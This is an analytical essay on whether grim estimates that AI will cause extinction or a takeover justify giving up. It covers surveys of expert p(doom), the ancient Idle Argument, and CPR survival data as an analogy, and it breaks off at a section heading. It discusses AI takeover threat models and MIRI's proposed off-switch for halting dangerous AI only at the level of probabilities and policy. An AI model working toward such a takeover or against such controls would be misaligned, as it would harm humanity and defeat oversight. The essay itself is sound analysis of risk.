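# Giving up or trying anyway when humanity's chances against advanced AI look poor

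## The grim estimates and the attitudes people take to them

Some people who study advanced artificial intelligence (AI) think it will probably kill everyone or leave humanity permanently powerless. Even if they are right, poor odds alone are not enough reason to give up, just as they are not for a bystander who starts chest compressions on a stranger who will probably die. Nor do they make every effort worthwhile. People who agree on the odds can still disagree about what to do.

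The question reached a mass audience in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, a leading AI company. He had spent three years there and at its rival OpenAI working on pretraining, the first and largest stage in making a language model. He wrote on X that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end ...", and his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, by PBS's count. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), replied publicly that Coxon was correct. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quoted Hubinger's own estimate of a chance above 10% that AI kills all humans within the next decade. Hubinger added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than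 people.

Neither man thought that existing models could do this. Coxon told CNN that the risk of extinction "right now" was nil, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. He feared later systems that improve themselves faster than people can supervise them. He accused both companies of irresponsibility, but also said that in four months at Anthropic he had not seen it compromise safety to beat competitors, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He left before any of his shares vested, which makes it somewhat less likely that his warning was a sales stunt. Hubinger was giving a personal view, not a company forecast, as Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* noted. The episode is good evidence of what some insiders believe, but much weaker evidence about the odds.

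People drew different lessons from Hubinger's number. The Irish Times opened a column by asking why anyone would invest in a pension. The radio station Gaydio reported that Darren Jones, a former British minister, cited the number in a letter calling for a new multinational treaty on AI. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, rejected the worry behind it, arguing that an AI powerful enough to exterminate humanity would also be intelligent enough to value it. Franzen disputes the odds, while the columnist and Jones start from the same odds and differ over what to do about them.

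### What p(doom) measures

People in the field use "p(doom)" to mean a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. It is a degree of belief, since there are no past cases to count. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, told the BBC in September 2026 that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. He still called 10% within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate".

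People mean different things by "doom", and sometimes one person uses it in several senses. In 2023 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, gave a 22% probability of an AI takeover, a 20% probability that most humans die within ten years of powerful AI being built, and a 46% probability that humanity has by then irreversibly messed up its future in any way. He asked readers to treat these figures as having half a significant digit, and said that on another day he might give 33% or 66% where he had given 50%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists him simply as "46%", next to Hinton at 10–20%. This makes him look like one of the gloomier experts, but his takeover figure would have put him close to Hinton. More recently, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quoted him as seeing "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of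 control in the very near term".

In September 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which could include outcomes well short of extinction. Windows Central described it as a 25% chance of AI "dooming us all".

People also repeat estimates with the wrong time span. Hubinger spoke of the next decade, which runs to 2036. The Irish Times attributed the figure to the "whistleblower" and moved the deadline to the 2030 World Cup. If the risk were spread evenly across the decade, a 10% chance by 2036 would mean about a 4% chance by the summer of 2030. The chance by then is probably lower still, because both men expect the danger to come from systems that do not exist yet.

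### How far the estimates spread

The broadest survey comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has questioned AI researchers since 2016. It collected its fourth round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The figures here come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the results. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and the analysis included 1,580 respondents. The main question was how likely future AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, with no deadline. The median answer was 10%, and the mean was 18.3%, pulled up by a minority who gave high numbers. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question (1,489 answers), 51% of researchers gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

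The median had been 5% a year earlier, so it doubled between the two rounds, although both rounds predate everything that alarmed the public in 2026. The survey also probably underweights the people closest to the most capable systems, because frontier companies now publish less at those six venues.

Forecasters with unusually good track records have given far lower numbers. In 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, 89 of these "superforecasters" took part in a tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute. They put the chance of AI causing human extinction by the end of the century at 0.38%, and the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity at 2.1%. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* quotes a figure of about 3% for extinction from the same tournament, but that estimate came from the tournament's AI specialists. The Irish Times compares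 the superforecasters' numbers with those of nine other forecasters, who in 2023 gave a 30.5% chance of a catastrophe killing most of humanity by 2200. The later deadline explains some of that gap, but it can hardly explain most of it.

IDM itself is about a newer panel, which used a much weaker definition of disaster. MIT researchers asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds in late 2025. The researchers defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The experts judged 18 of the 24 risks more than 10% likely to reach that level by 2030. A million deaths would be terrible, but they are about one eight-thousandth of humanity, so this "more than 10%" and Hubinger's refer to different events.

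Insiders who agree to speak tend to be more pessimistic. In autumn 2026 Palisade Research, a non-profit, released interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at roughly 50%. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10%, a number he finds absurdly high. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports Palisade's caution that it approached people through its contacts and that staff from safety teams are over-represented.

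A few people are close to certain that advanced AI will lead to disaster. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks that nobody can control a superintelligence permanently, at 99.9%, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, at above 95%. At the opposite extreme, it lists Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, at below 0.01%.

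Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast into premises, then sorted the premises by type and looked for contradictions between optimists and pessimists. On existential risk, the two groups differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect, rather than in their values. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both treat extinction as unacceptable but disagree about how fast capability will arrive and whether people can recover from a failure. The study covers only what guests said on one podcast, and the arguments they gave may not be the reasons they hold their beliefs. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found a compatible pattern among 111 AI experts, who clustered around two views of AI, as a tool that people can control or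 as an agent that they cannot. The least worried experts also knew the least about AI safety concepts, though causation could run either way, since worried people have more reason to read about them.

Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, is harsher. In a passage quoted by The Irish Times, she writes that predictions are all over the place "because we are clueless", and so we can learn little about the world from them. That is a fair warning against relying on any single figure, including the reassuring ones, though Véliz herself suspects that the superforecasters are nearer the truth.

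### With effort or without it

A p(doom) can be a forecast that accounts for everything, including the work people will do to prevent the disaster, or it can be the chance of disaster if they do little. Readers can almost never tell from a headline which is meant, and this is the most important ambiguity for anyone deciding what to do.

The two are easy to relate. Let *e* be the chance that people make a serious effort, *p₁* the probability of doom if they do, and *p₀* the probability if they do not. Then the forecast with everything counted in is

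p(doom) = *e* × *p₁* + (1 − *e*) × *p₀*.

Someone might think doom is 80% likely with a serious effort to prevent it and 95% likely without one, and give that effort a one-in-three chance of happening. Her overall p(doom) is then 90%, though she thinks survival is four times as likely with the effort (20%) as without it (5%). Another person might put doom at 90% with or without the effort and report the same figure. A person's p(doom) alone therefore doesn't show whether she thinks the effort would improve the odds.

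Christiano is unusual in having estimated the risk both with and without efforts to prevent it. His 2023 figures put the chance of AI takeover at 22%, assuming realistic efforts. In discussion afterwards, he guessed 50% with no policy effort at all. He also complained, reasonably, that "no effort" is not well defined, because companies would presumably still fix whatever made their products unsellable, and it is unclear whether that counts.

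The MIT panel's group estimates show the same gap. When the researchers modelled cost-effective countermeasures, all 24 risks fell, and the number above 10% dropped from 18 to five.

The wording of a question alone might change people's answers a lot. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) adapted the AI Impacts question for the audience of a talk at Harvard in March 2026, adding an instruction to assume that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded" by outside intervention. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, the median response rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. AI researchers who answered the question without that instruction in 2023 gave a median of 5%. Kestin and Soares list the added instruction as one possible cause of the difference, along with an audience that chose to attend a talk on extinction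 and more than two years of AI progress. Their data can't separate these causes. The audience's estimates assume that outsiders largely do not step in, so it would be a mistake to quote them as forecasts for the actual world.

The talk drew on Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title is also a conditional claim that everyone dies if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. A person could be nearly certain of that and still think survival likely if he also expected governments to stop anyone from building it. Yudkowsky does not expect them to, but that is a separate belief about politics.

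Hubinger's figure is harder to interpret. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, reported it as the risk "without proper safeguards", which would mean that good safeguards could lower it. Hubinger's post, as other outlets quote it, contains no such condition. His remark that the field is not clearly on track suggests that his forecast takes current efforts into account and judges them inadequate, though he did not say so explicitly. If so, the figure already reflects some credit for his own team's work, and if everyone stopped that work because of the figure, the risk would be higher.

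### Four attitudes to the same number

"Pessimism", "fatalism", "defeatism" and "resignation" mean different things, though writers on the subject use them almost interchangeably. Four invented people who all put p(doom) at 90% can illustrate the differences.

Pessimism is the belief that a bad outcome is likely, and that belief doesn't by itself determine what someone should do. Marta, for example, keeps working at an institute that tests AI models for dangerous abilities even though she expects the whole effort to fail.

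Fatalism is the belief that the outcome will be the same whatever anyone does. In the terms used above, *p₁* equals *p₀*. Even someone who thought that AI had only a 5% chance of killing everyone would be a fatalist if they also thought that no human choice could change that chance. Tom is a fatalist who puts the chance at 90%. He ignores AI when he votes. He might sign a petition for a moratorium to please a friend, because he thinks signing it does neither good nor harm.

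Ines turned down a job alongside Marta at the institute and stayed in insurance. She is not a fatalist, because she grants that the institute improves the odds a little. But she thinks it would be a bad use of five years to do work that will very probably come to nothing. Her attitude is defeatism, the judgement that effort is not worth making because success is unlikely.

Then there is Ravi, who held Marta's job before her and left in the spring. He has no argument against the work and hopes that others will carry on with it. He is worn out, and has stopped reading the news. Resignation means ceasing to try, in action or in feeling, whatever the reason, and the reason need not be a belief about AI at all. (It can also happen in feeling alone, in someone who still turns up at the office.)

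Confusing these attitudes leads people to answer the wrong one. The Irish Times ended its column by telling readers not to be fatalistic, since the odds of humans still existing in 2030 are almost 90%. That answers pessimism, but Tom could accept the figure and remain just as fatalistic, because his view is about whether anyone can change the odds. Evidence about what research and law can achieve is relevant to his view. It wouldn't change Ines's mind, since she already believes that the work helps a little and disputes only whether so small a chance is worth her time. Ravi's attitude doesn't depend on either kind of argument.

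People were arguing about which attitude fits poor odds before Coxon resigned. Yudkowsky gave the argument a slogan in a 2022 post on "dying with dignity", and the 2025 book brought the grim forecast to general readers. In 2026 newspapers began covering it after the resignations and then the calls from company heads to slow down. That September, Prospect wrote of "the current AI fatalism", but doubted a New York Times editorial's cheerful reply that humanity had avoided apocalypse before and could do so again. In early November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey of AI researchers in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems.

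## The argument for giving up, premise by premise

Ines, who turned down the job at the institute, could set out her reasons as three premises and a conclusion:

1. Disaster is very likely.
2. Nothing that I or we can do would change that by a worthwhile amount.
3. Trying has real costs.
4. So the effort is better spent on something else.

If "a worthwhile amount" means enough to justify what Ines would give up, the conclusion follows. People reason this way about ordinary long shots, such as a lawsuit they would probably lose, and nobody calls them fatalists. Anyone who thinks Ines is wrong has to find a false premise. Showing that disaster is less likely than she thinks won't help, because her argument works without its first line. If nothing she could do would help enough to justify what she would give up, she should do something else, whatever the odds.

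### Why the odds alone settle nothing

Let *p₀* again be the probability of doom if people make no serious effort, and *p₁* the probability if they do. The difference made is the chance of survival with the effort minus the chance without it, which equals *p₀* − *p₁*. (If the effort backfires, this is negative.) Let *V* be the value someone places on survival, and *c* the cost of trying, in the same units and including whatever else she could have done with the time. Then trying is worth it when

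(*p₀* − *p₁*) × *V* > *c*.

This assumes that she weighs outcomes by their probability, which some philosophers reject when the probabilities are tiny. If she does, only the gap between the two probabilities matters, so raising both by thirty percentage points would not change the answer.

The value of trying depends on how much it lowers the chance of doom, and p(doom) alone doesn't show that. In one hypothetical world, doom is 95% likely if nobody tries to prevent it and 90% likely if people do. In another, it is 20% likely whatever anyone does. The first world is much more dangerous, but volunteers would do more good there, because they could raise the chance of survival from 5% to 10%, while in the second it would stay at 80% with or without them.

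The level of risk can limit how much an effort helps. If doom would still be 99% likely with the effort, then the effort can't have improved the odds by more than one percentage point, because the chance of avoiding doom is only 1% even with it. This is the strongest support for the first premise. But people who give a figure of 99% rarely say that it assumes the effort. Someone who thinks that a serious effort would certainly succeed, but has only a 1% chance of happening, could also report 99%, and she would have strong reason to help make it happen.

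The risk also changes what else is worth doing. If disaster will probably come within ten years, a pension or a slow climb to a senior job is worth less, while time with a young daughter may be worth more. High odds of disaster can therefore reduce or increase what Ines would sacrifice by trying, depending on what she would do instead.

### The Idle Argument

Tom, the fatalist, doesn't need these calculations for his argument. He says that AI will either kill everyone or it won't, and that effort is wasted in the first case and unnecessary in the second, so there is no point in trying.

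Greek philosophers knew this reasoning as the *argos logos*, or Idle Argument. Cicero, in *De Fato* (44 BC, translated by H. Rackham in 1942), applies it to illness. If you are fated to recover, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor. If you are fated not to recover, you won't, whether or not you call one. One or the other is fated, so there is no point in calling a doctor. Cicero thought the name was a good one, because anyone who obeyed the argument would do nothing at all. He also noticed that the argument can be made without fate, by starting from the claim that it has always been true, or always been false, that you will recover.

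The best-known reply came from Chrysippus, a Stoic of the third century BC. He believed that everything is fated, so he had to show that the conclusion doesn't follow even if that is true. According to Cicero, he distinguished simple facts from complex ones. It may be a simple fact that Socrates will die on a given day, whatever he does. But Laius can't be fated to have a son, Oedipus, whether or not he sleeps with a woman, and Milo can't be fated to wrestle at Olympia whether or not he has an opponent. Similarly, you may be fated to recover *because* you call the doctor, in which case the call is fated too. Rackham translates the term for such linked events as "condestinate".

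The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this reply "exactly right" as an answer to the claim that calling the doctor has no effect. But the reply doesn't show that the patient is free to call. Carneades, a later critic of the Stoics, attacked that weakness. He argued that if prior causes settle everything, nothing is in our power. But something is in our power, so fate does not settle everything. *De Fato* reports his argument with approval. Scholars still disagree about how much of the old objection survives. *Alexander of Aphrodisias’ Lazy Arguments against Stoic Determinism* (2022) defends one ancient version of the Idle Argument as a real problem for the Stoics, but concedes that many of Alexander's other arguments against them fail.

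Doubting free will isn't enough to support Tom's claim that effort would be useless. Someone can believe that prior causes settle every choice and still believe that doctors cure people.

### Where the inference fails

In *Bringing About the Past*, Dummett (1964) took his example from London during the bombing, where he says the fatalist argument was very popular. The siren sounds and a man sets off for the air-raid shelter. A fatalist tells him that either he is going to be killed by a bomb or he isn't. If he is, his precautions will be ineffective, and if he isn't, they are unnecessary. People applied this reasoning even to single bombs, saying that a bomb that was going to kill you "had your number on it".

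Some philosophers reject the argument's first step, that statements about the future are already true or false. Dummett grants that step. He also grants the fatalist's inference from "the man will survive" to "the man will survive if he takes no precautions." He objects to the next inference, that the precautions will therefore have no effect.

The problem is the meaning of "if". On the simplest reading that makes the fatalist's earlier move valid, "if A, then B" is false only when A happens and B doesn't. Suppose the man does go to the shelter. Then "he takes no precautions" is false, so every sentence that begins "if he takes no precautions" is true on this reading, including both "if he takes no precautions, he will not be killed" and "if he takes no precautions, he will be killed". He can't learn from either what would have happened in the street. For the shelter to be effective, Dummett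 requires that the man will live if he goes and be killed if he doesn't, and the fatalist has said nothing to rule that out.

In the blog post *The Idle Argument* (2005), a skydiver uses the same reasoning to decide whether to open his parachute. According to the post, the premises about surviving or dying "no matter what" can be read in two ways, and the argument switches between them.

Counting people may make the gap easier to see. Suppose that 1,000 people hear the siren. If they all stay in the street, 100 will die, and if they all shelter, ten will. Suppose also that the shelter kills nobody who would have lived outside. Then ten people die either way, 900 live either way, and 90 live only because they shelter. The fatalist wrongly counts those 90 with the 900, so he sees ten people whom the shelter could not save and 990 who did not need it.

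The same count works for the world where effort cuts the chance of doom from 95% to 90%, assuming that effort never makes a safe future dangerous. Out of a hundred equally likely futures, ninety end in disaster with or without the effort, five are safe regardless, and five are safe only if people make the effort. Tom is right that each future either ends in disaster or doesn't, but he is wrong that the effort is superfluous in all ten safe ones, because five of them depend on it.

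His inference holds only if no future could depend on the effort. Some precautions are useless, as an umbrella is against a bomb, but people know that from what they know about umbrellas and bombs. They couldn't have worked it out from the fact that a person will either be killed or not. Someone who wants to prove from logic alone that every action is useless has to accept much more. Berkovski, in *Logical fatalism and causal nihilism*, argues that a related form of fatalism, which tries to prove from logic that nobody has any power of choice, commits its defenders to denying causation.

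Nobody in this dispute defends inaction, but logicians haven't agreed on every detail of what is wrong with the argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that Chrysippus's reply defeats the version without "fated", but says it is not at all clear exactly where that version goes wrong. Bledin's *Fatalism and the Logic of Unconditionals* examines a variant built on conditionals with words like "whatever", and argues that many of these sentences do not entail their main clause, although they look as if they must. The open question is which rule of logic to restrict.

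The Idle Argument would also justify recklessness. *More fatalism* (2008), another blog post, repeats a version from Jonathan Ichikawa in which a captain sights a foreign frigate when tensions between two countries are high. He reasons that there will either be a battle or not, and that firing his cannons now does no harm either way, so he may as well fire. The head of an AI company could argue in the same way for releasing an untested system, and anyone who gives up because "it will happen or it won't" has to accept that argument too.

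Dummett does allow one case in which a prediction implies powerlessness. He argues that if I can predict from causal laws that an event will not happen, I can't consistently believe that I have the power to bring it about. A person who knew in this way that humanity would not survive would have to conclude that she could not save it. But a p(doom) of 90% is not knowledge of that kind, and many grim forecasts rest partly on predictions about what people will choose to do. Someone who expects disaster because she expects nobody, herself included, to work on the problem can't give that forecast as her reason for not working on it, because if she did work on it, one of the forecast's assumptions would be false.

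### "If anyone builds it, everyone dies"

Critics sometimes call a warning fatalistic when it is nearly the opposite. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) applies the word to Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The paper compares three manifesto-like texts, each representing a camp in the argument over AI: MIRI's text for people who fear extinction, a 2023 manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen for those who want technology to go faster, and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) for scholars who study present harms such as bias and surveillance. It examines, among other things, whether each text treats the course of AI as inevitable or leaves people room to change it.

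They describe MIRI's account as "explicitly fatalistic", but the same sentence says MIRI expects catastrophe "unless urgent, drastic intervention is undertaken", and they then acknowledge that MIRI sees a narrow window to act. That exception matters if fatalism means what it usually means in philosophy. Blog of the APA's *David Foster Wallace and the Challenge of Fatalism* (2019) quotes a definition from *The Oxford Companion to Philosophy*, on which action is pointless because "the future will be the same no matter what we do". The post criticizes the definition as unhelpful, but it is precise enough to test the label by asking whether MIRI thinks the future will be the same whatever people do.

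But MIRI's own text suggests that it thinks trying could lower the risk. In *The Problem*, the document that Oldenburg and Papyshev analysed, the institute's research leadership puts the chance of extinction "upward of 90%" if there is no "aggressive near-term policy response". That is an estimate of *p₀*, the risk without the effort. Calculating the difference the effort would make also requires *p₁*, the risk with such a response, which that sentence doesn't give. MIRI does say, however, that it wants to outline policies that might avert the catastrophe, which would be an odd aim if it thought the two figures were equal.

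MIRI repeatedly says that the action it demands would change the outcome. The demands alone wouldn't prove much, since someone might sign a petition just to please a friend. On its home page, MIRI says that survival "depends on delaying" superintelligence. It wants governments to build an "off-switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional ability to halt dangerous AI work. MIRI (2024) adds that the off-switch could prevent extinction only if it reached far enough and people used it in time. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), members of its governance team compare several possible futures, including one much like today's light regulation and one in which countries sabotage each other's projects. They judge the risk unacceptable in all of them except the one in which the world builds the off-switch and halts dangerous AI work.

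MIRI can be very pessimistic about politics without being fatalist. Malo Bourgon of MIRI told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the political will to stop does not exist yet (testimony on openparliament.ca). He concluded that countries should build that ability now so that they have the option to stop later. Tom would see no point in having the option, since he thinks using it would not change the outcome.

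The book title "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" also appears as a slogan in MIRI's *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats*, beside a call for a globally coordinated ban. There it is a warning, like "if you touch that wire, you'll die". The fatalist version would be "whether or not anyone builds it, everyone dies". Dummett's point about "if" applies here too, since on the weak reading the slogan would be true in any world where nobody built superintelligence, even if building it would have been safe. MIRI plainly means the stronger claim that building it would cause the deaths.

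The message does come close to fatalism, though, for alignment researchers who can't imagine doing anything else. In the same briefing, MIRI doubts that even a well-funded crash programme on alignment would identify adequate solutions. A researcher who believes this will conclude that her own work is nearly useless, even if a ban would save everyone. A diplomat could agree with the whole briefing and still think his own work could help.

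Oldenburg and Papyshev also find determinism in the other two texts. Andreessen ties prosperity to free markets and treats the alternatives as doomed to fail. DAIR, on their reading, expects AI to entrench inequality unless communities take power over it. In each case they object to a prediction of the form "this will happen unless people do what we recommend". That standard is too broad, because it would also count a surgeon who says "you will die without an operation" as a fatalist. Elsewhere they use "fatalism" more strictly, to describe some critical scholarship which suggests that AI's harms run so deep that governing it is futile.

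Their better complaint is that MIRI presents only one way out, which narrows the choices governments consider. If a weaker treaty or better monitoring would also cut the risk substantially, MIRI is overconfident about its remedy. Even then, MIRI would not be fatalist, because it believes people can change the outcome.

### The premise that remains

The slogan that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence does turn into fatalism if we add that someone will build it whatever anyone does. It then follows that everyone dies whatever anyone does. Unlike the Idle Argument, this is valid, so a critic has to deny one of its premises. The added premise is a claim about companies, governments and computer chips, and people who expect superintelligence disagree about it. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. According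 to Axios' *First look* (2026), its researchers accept that people can't stave it off for ever, but think they can slow it down enough for the world to be ready. So they grant that someone will eventually build it, but deny that this must kill everyone.

Ines's argument depends in the same way on her claim that nothing she or anyone else can do would help enough. Chrysippus and Dummett can't refute that claim, because she never said that logic alone makes effort useless. A high p(doom) doesn't prove it either. The evidence so far is mostly expert judgement. Christiano's rough estimates of the chance of AI takeover, with and without efforts to prevent it, differ by 28 percentage points. The MIT panel also estimated that countermeasures would help, though the catastrophes it considered were much smaller. A sceptic can fairly object that people who work on a problem tend to believe that work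 on it helps.

Doubting that effort will help doesn't make its expected benefit zero. Suppose Ines thinks there is an 80% chance that nothing would help and a 20% chance that a serious effort would cut the risk by ten percentage points. The expected reduction is then 0.2 × 10, or two percentage points. For it to be zero, she would have to be certain that nothing works, or think that some efforts would do as much harm as others do good.

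But the two points would be the combined effect of everyone's work, and Ines would be one employee of one institute. She can reject everything Tom says and still turn down the job if she has good reason to think her five years there would add too little.

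## The CPR analogy: what it shows and where it breaks

Most people can see why Ines turned down a long shot. Yet most people also think that when a stranger's heart stops, a bystander should try cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), even though most patients die anyway. CPR means pressing hard on the chest so that some blood still reaches the brain, usually until an ambulance crew takes over.

The CPR analogy is only an illustration and can't show that work on AI risk is worth doing. It is useful because researchers have estimated the chance of survival with and without CPR, while nobody has measured humanity's chance of survival with and without work on AI risk.

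### How much CPR improves the odds

The Cardiac Arrest Registry to Enhance Survival (CARES, 2026) collects cases from much of the United States. For 2025 it counted 140,427 people whose hearts stopped outside hospital for reasons other than injury and whom emergency crews tried to revive. About 10.5% of them left hospital alive. Excluding cases in nursing homes and healthcare facilities and those where a crew saw the collapse, 12.9% survived if a bystander had started CPR and 7.7% if none had.

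The chance of death is 92.3% without CPR (*p₀*) and 87.1% with it (*p₁*). The difference is 5.2 percentage points, or one extra survivor for about every 19 attempts. If the whole gap is due to CPR, then of every 100 people who get it, about 87 die anyway, about eight would have lived without it, and about five live because of it.

Ingela Hasselqvist-Ax and colleagues found a bigger gap in a Swedish study of 30,381 cases from 1990 to 2011, published in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2015. According to Healio's *CPR before EMS arrival beneficial; cellphone dispatch of laypersons effective* (2015), 10.5% of patients who got CPR before the ambulance came were alive after 30 days, compared with 4.0% of those who didn't.

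Some of that gap has other causes, because these studies are observational. In the Swedish data, according to Cheung and Gao's *Bystander-initiated CPR associated with improved survival*, the patients without early CPR were older (a median age of 74, against 69), more likely to have collapsed at home, and less likely to have a heart rhythm that a defibrillator can correct. The American figures have a similar problem. According to CARES, bystanders gave CPR in 50.6% of the collapses they saw and 36.0% of those that nobody saw, and people whose collapse a bystander sees survive more often in any case (16.1% against 4.3%).

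The Swedish researchers found that early CPR multiplied the odds of survival by 2.15 after they adjusted for age, sex, place, heart rhythm, ambulance delay and several other factors. A 4.0% chance is odds of 1 to 24, and multiplying by 2.15 gives roughly 1 to 11, or 8.2%. That would mean about 24 attempts per extra survivor, or between about 19 and 31 given the study's margin of error. Adjustment can correct only for what the registry recorded, so the true number could lie outside that range. Karolinska Institutet, where several of the researchers worked, less cautiously called the result a "powerful effect" in *Swift intervention doubles survival rate from cardiac arrest* (2015).

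| Comparison | Survival with early CPR | Survival without | Difference made | Attempts per extra survivor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARES, 2025 | 12.9% | 7.7% | 5.2 points | 19 |
| CARES, 2025, survival without severe brain damage | 10.8% | 5.8% | 4.9 points | 20 |
| Swedish study, raw | 10.5% | 4.0% | 6.5 points | 15 |
| Swedish study, adjusted | 8.2% | 4.0% | 4.2 points | 24 |

(The differences come from unrounded figures.)

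The same Swedish group ran a randomised trial in Stockholm, in which a phone system alerted trained volunteers near some patients but not others. The alerts raised the share of patients who got bystander CPR from 48% to 62%. But the trial's main outcome was whether anyone started CPR, so it provides little evidence about how many lives CPR saves. A trial that could settle that question would be unethical, because half of the bystanders would have to withhold CPR.

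Survival falls sharply as CPR is delayed. In Sweden, 15.6% of patients survived when CPR began within three minutes of collapse, 8.7% when it began after four to eight minutes, 4% after nine to 14, and 0.9% after more than 14. *Association Between Delays in Time to Bystander CPR and Survival*, a 2023 analysis of 78,048 American cases, found the same pattern, with odds of survival 27% lower when CPR began after four or five minutes than when it began within one.

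Those figures show survival falling, but measuring how much CPR still helps requires comparing late CPR with none. Evan O'Keefe and colleagues made that comparison in 198,869 cases, in preliminary work described in the American Heart Association's *Starting bystander CPR within 10 minutes of cardiac arrest may improve survival* (2024). About 12% of patients without bystander CPR survived. Those who got it within two minutes were 81% more likely to survive, and those who waited up to ten minutes were 19% more likely. After ten minutes there was no gain. Taken at face value, these figures imply one extra survivor for about every ten prompt attempts, one for more than forty late ones, and none for attempts after ten minutes, although the bystander works just as hard each time.

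### The conditions that make starting right

A 5% improvement in someone's chance of living can justify a great deal or very little, depending on everything else in the situation. Starting CPR is an easy decision because

- researchers have measured the benefit, at least roughly;
- it costs the rescuer little;
- the rescuer rarely has a better use for those minutes;
- instructors know the technique and can teach it in an afternoon;
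- the patient could hardly end up worse off.

Work on AI risk meets none of these conditions as cleanly, and some of them it may not meet at all.

The CPR figures are frequencies counted over many patients, while humanity is a single case whose outcome is still open. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that any estimate should start from the base rate for human extinction, which is zero, though it admits that this is only mild comfort. The zero is weaker evidence than it looks, because people who count the extinctions of their own species will always get zero. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects more broadly in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims have to be open to proof or disproof. She was talking about predictions of extinction, but claims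 to have reduced the risk are no easier to test. If humanity is still here in 2040, Marta won't know whether her institute contributed.

Effort can still make sense in a one-off case, since most bystanders only get one case too. A woman who does CPR once in her life will probably watch the patient die, and the average that makes her attempt worthwhile comes from other people's attempts. But she can rely on the record of those attempts, while Marta has to estimate the benefit of her work by reasoning about how it might help. Someone who knew why the brain needs blood could have used such reasoning to justify trying chest compressions before anyone had counted survivors. But reasoning without a record leaves much more room for error, including about whether the work helps or harms.

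**A career takes far more time than CPR.** The median ambulance takes 7.6 minutes to arrive, according to CARES. If it takes about 24 attempts to save one extra person, and each lasts until the ambulance comes, bystanders spend about three hours of hard physical work per life saved, and few uses of three hours are worth more. (Even so, some people can't do it. *What factors delay initiation of bystander CPR in out-of-hospital cardiac arrest?* cites research in which up to a third of bystanders didn't give CPR even with a dispatcher instructing them by phone.) Ines would have given up five years for what she thinks is a tiny share of the effect.

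Her choice is closer to learning CPR than to performing it. According to NEJM Journal Watch, some three million Swedes trained in CPR over about 30 years, in a country where about 10,000 people a year have a cardiac arrest outside hospital. If that number held steady, Sweden trained about ten people for every arrest, and many of them will never use what they learned. Their time wasn't wasted, because nobody knew in advance which of them would be there when someone collapsed. But a first-aid course takes an afternoon. If it took five years, far fewer people would take it, and it would be hard to blame those who didn't.

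What a rescuer gives up by trying also depends on what else they could do. On the platform, the alternative is catching a train, whereas Ines could spend her five years with her family or on other work that saves lives more reliably. Even with CPR, a second bystander may do more good by running for a defibrillator than by waiting to take over the compressions. People who want to reduce AI risk face that sort of choice all the time, but they have no survival figures for comparing the options.

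Doctors still argue about the details of CPR, such as whether bystanders should give breaths as well as compressions. *Association between type of bystander cardiopulmonary resuscitation and survival*, a Swedish comparison, reports unadjusted survival rates of 15% with standard CPR and 11% with compressions alone. Both sides agree that the bystander should push on the chest.

People who worry about AI disagree about how likely alignment research is to work, whereas first-aid instructors agree that chest compressions are worth doing. Hubinger works on alignment, so he presumably thinks the research might succeed. MIRI expects the field's current methods to fail and hopes governments will act instead.

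This doesn't make either kind of work pointless. If Marta thinks there's a one-in-four chance that her side of the argument is right, she can multiply the benefit by a quarter and see whether the work is still worth doing. The calculation is harder if her work might do harm.

### Could the effort make things worse?

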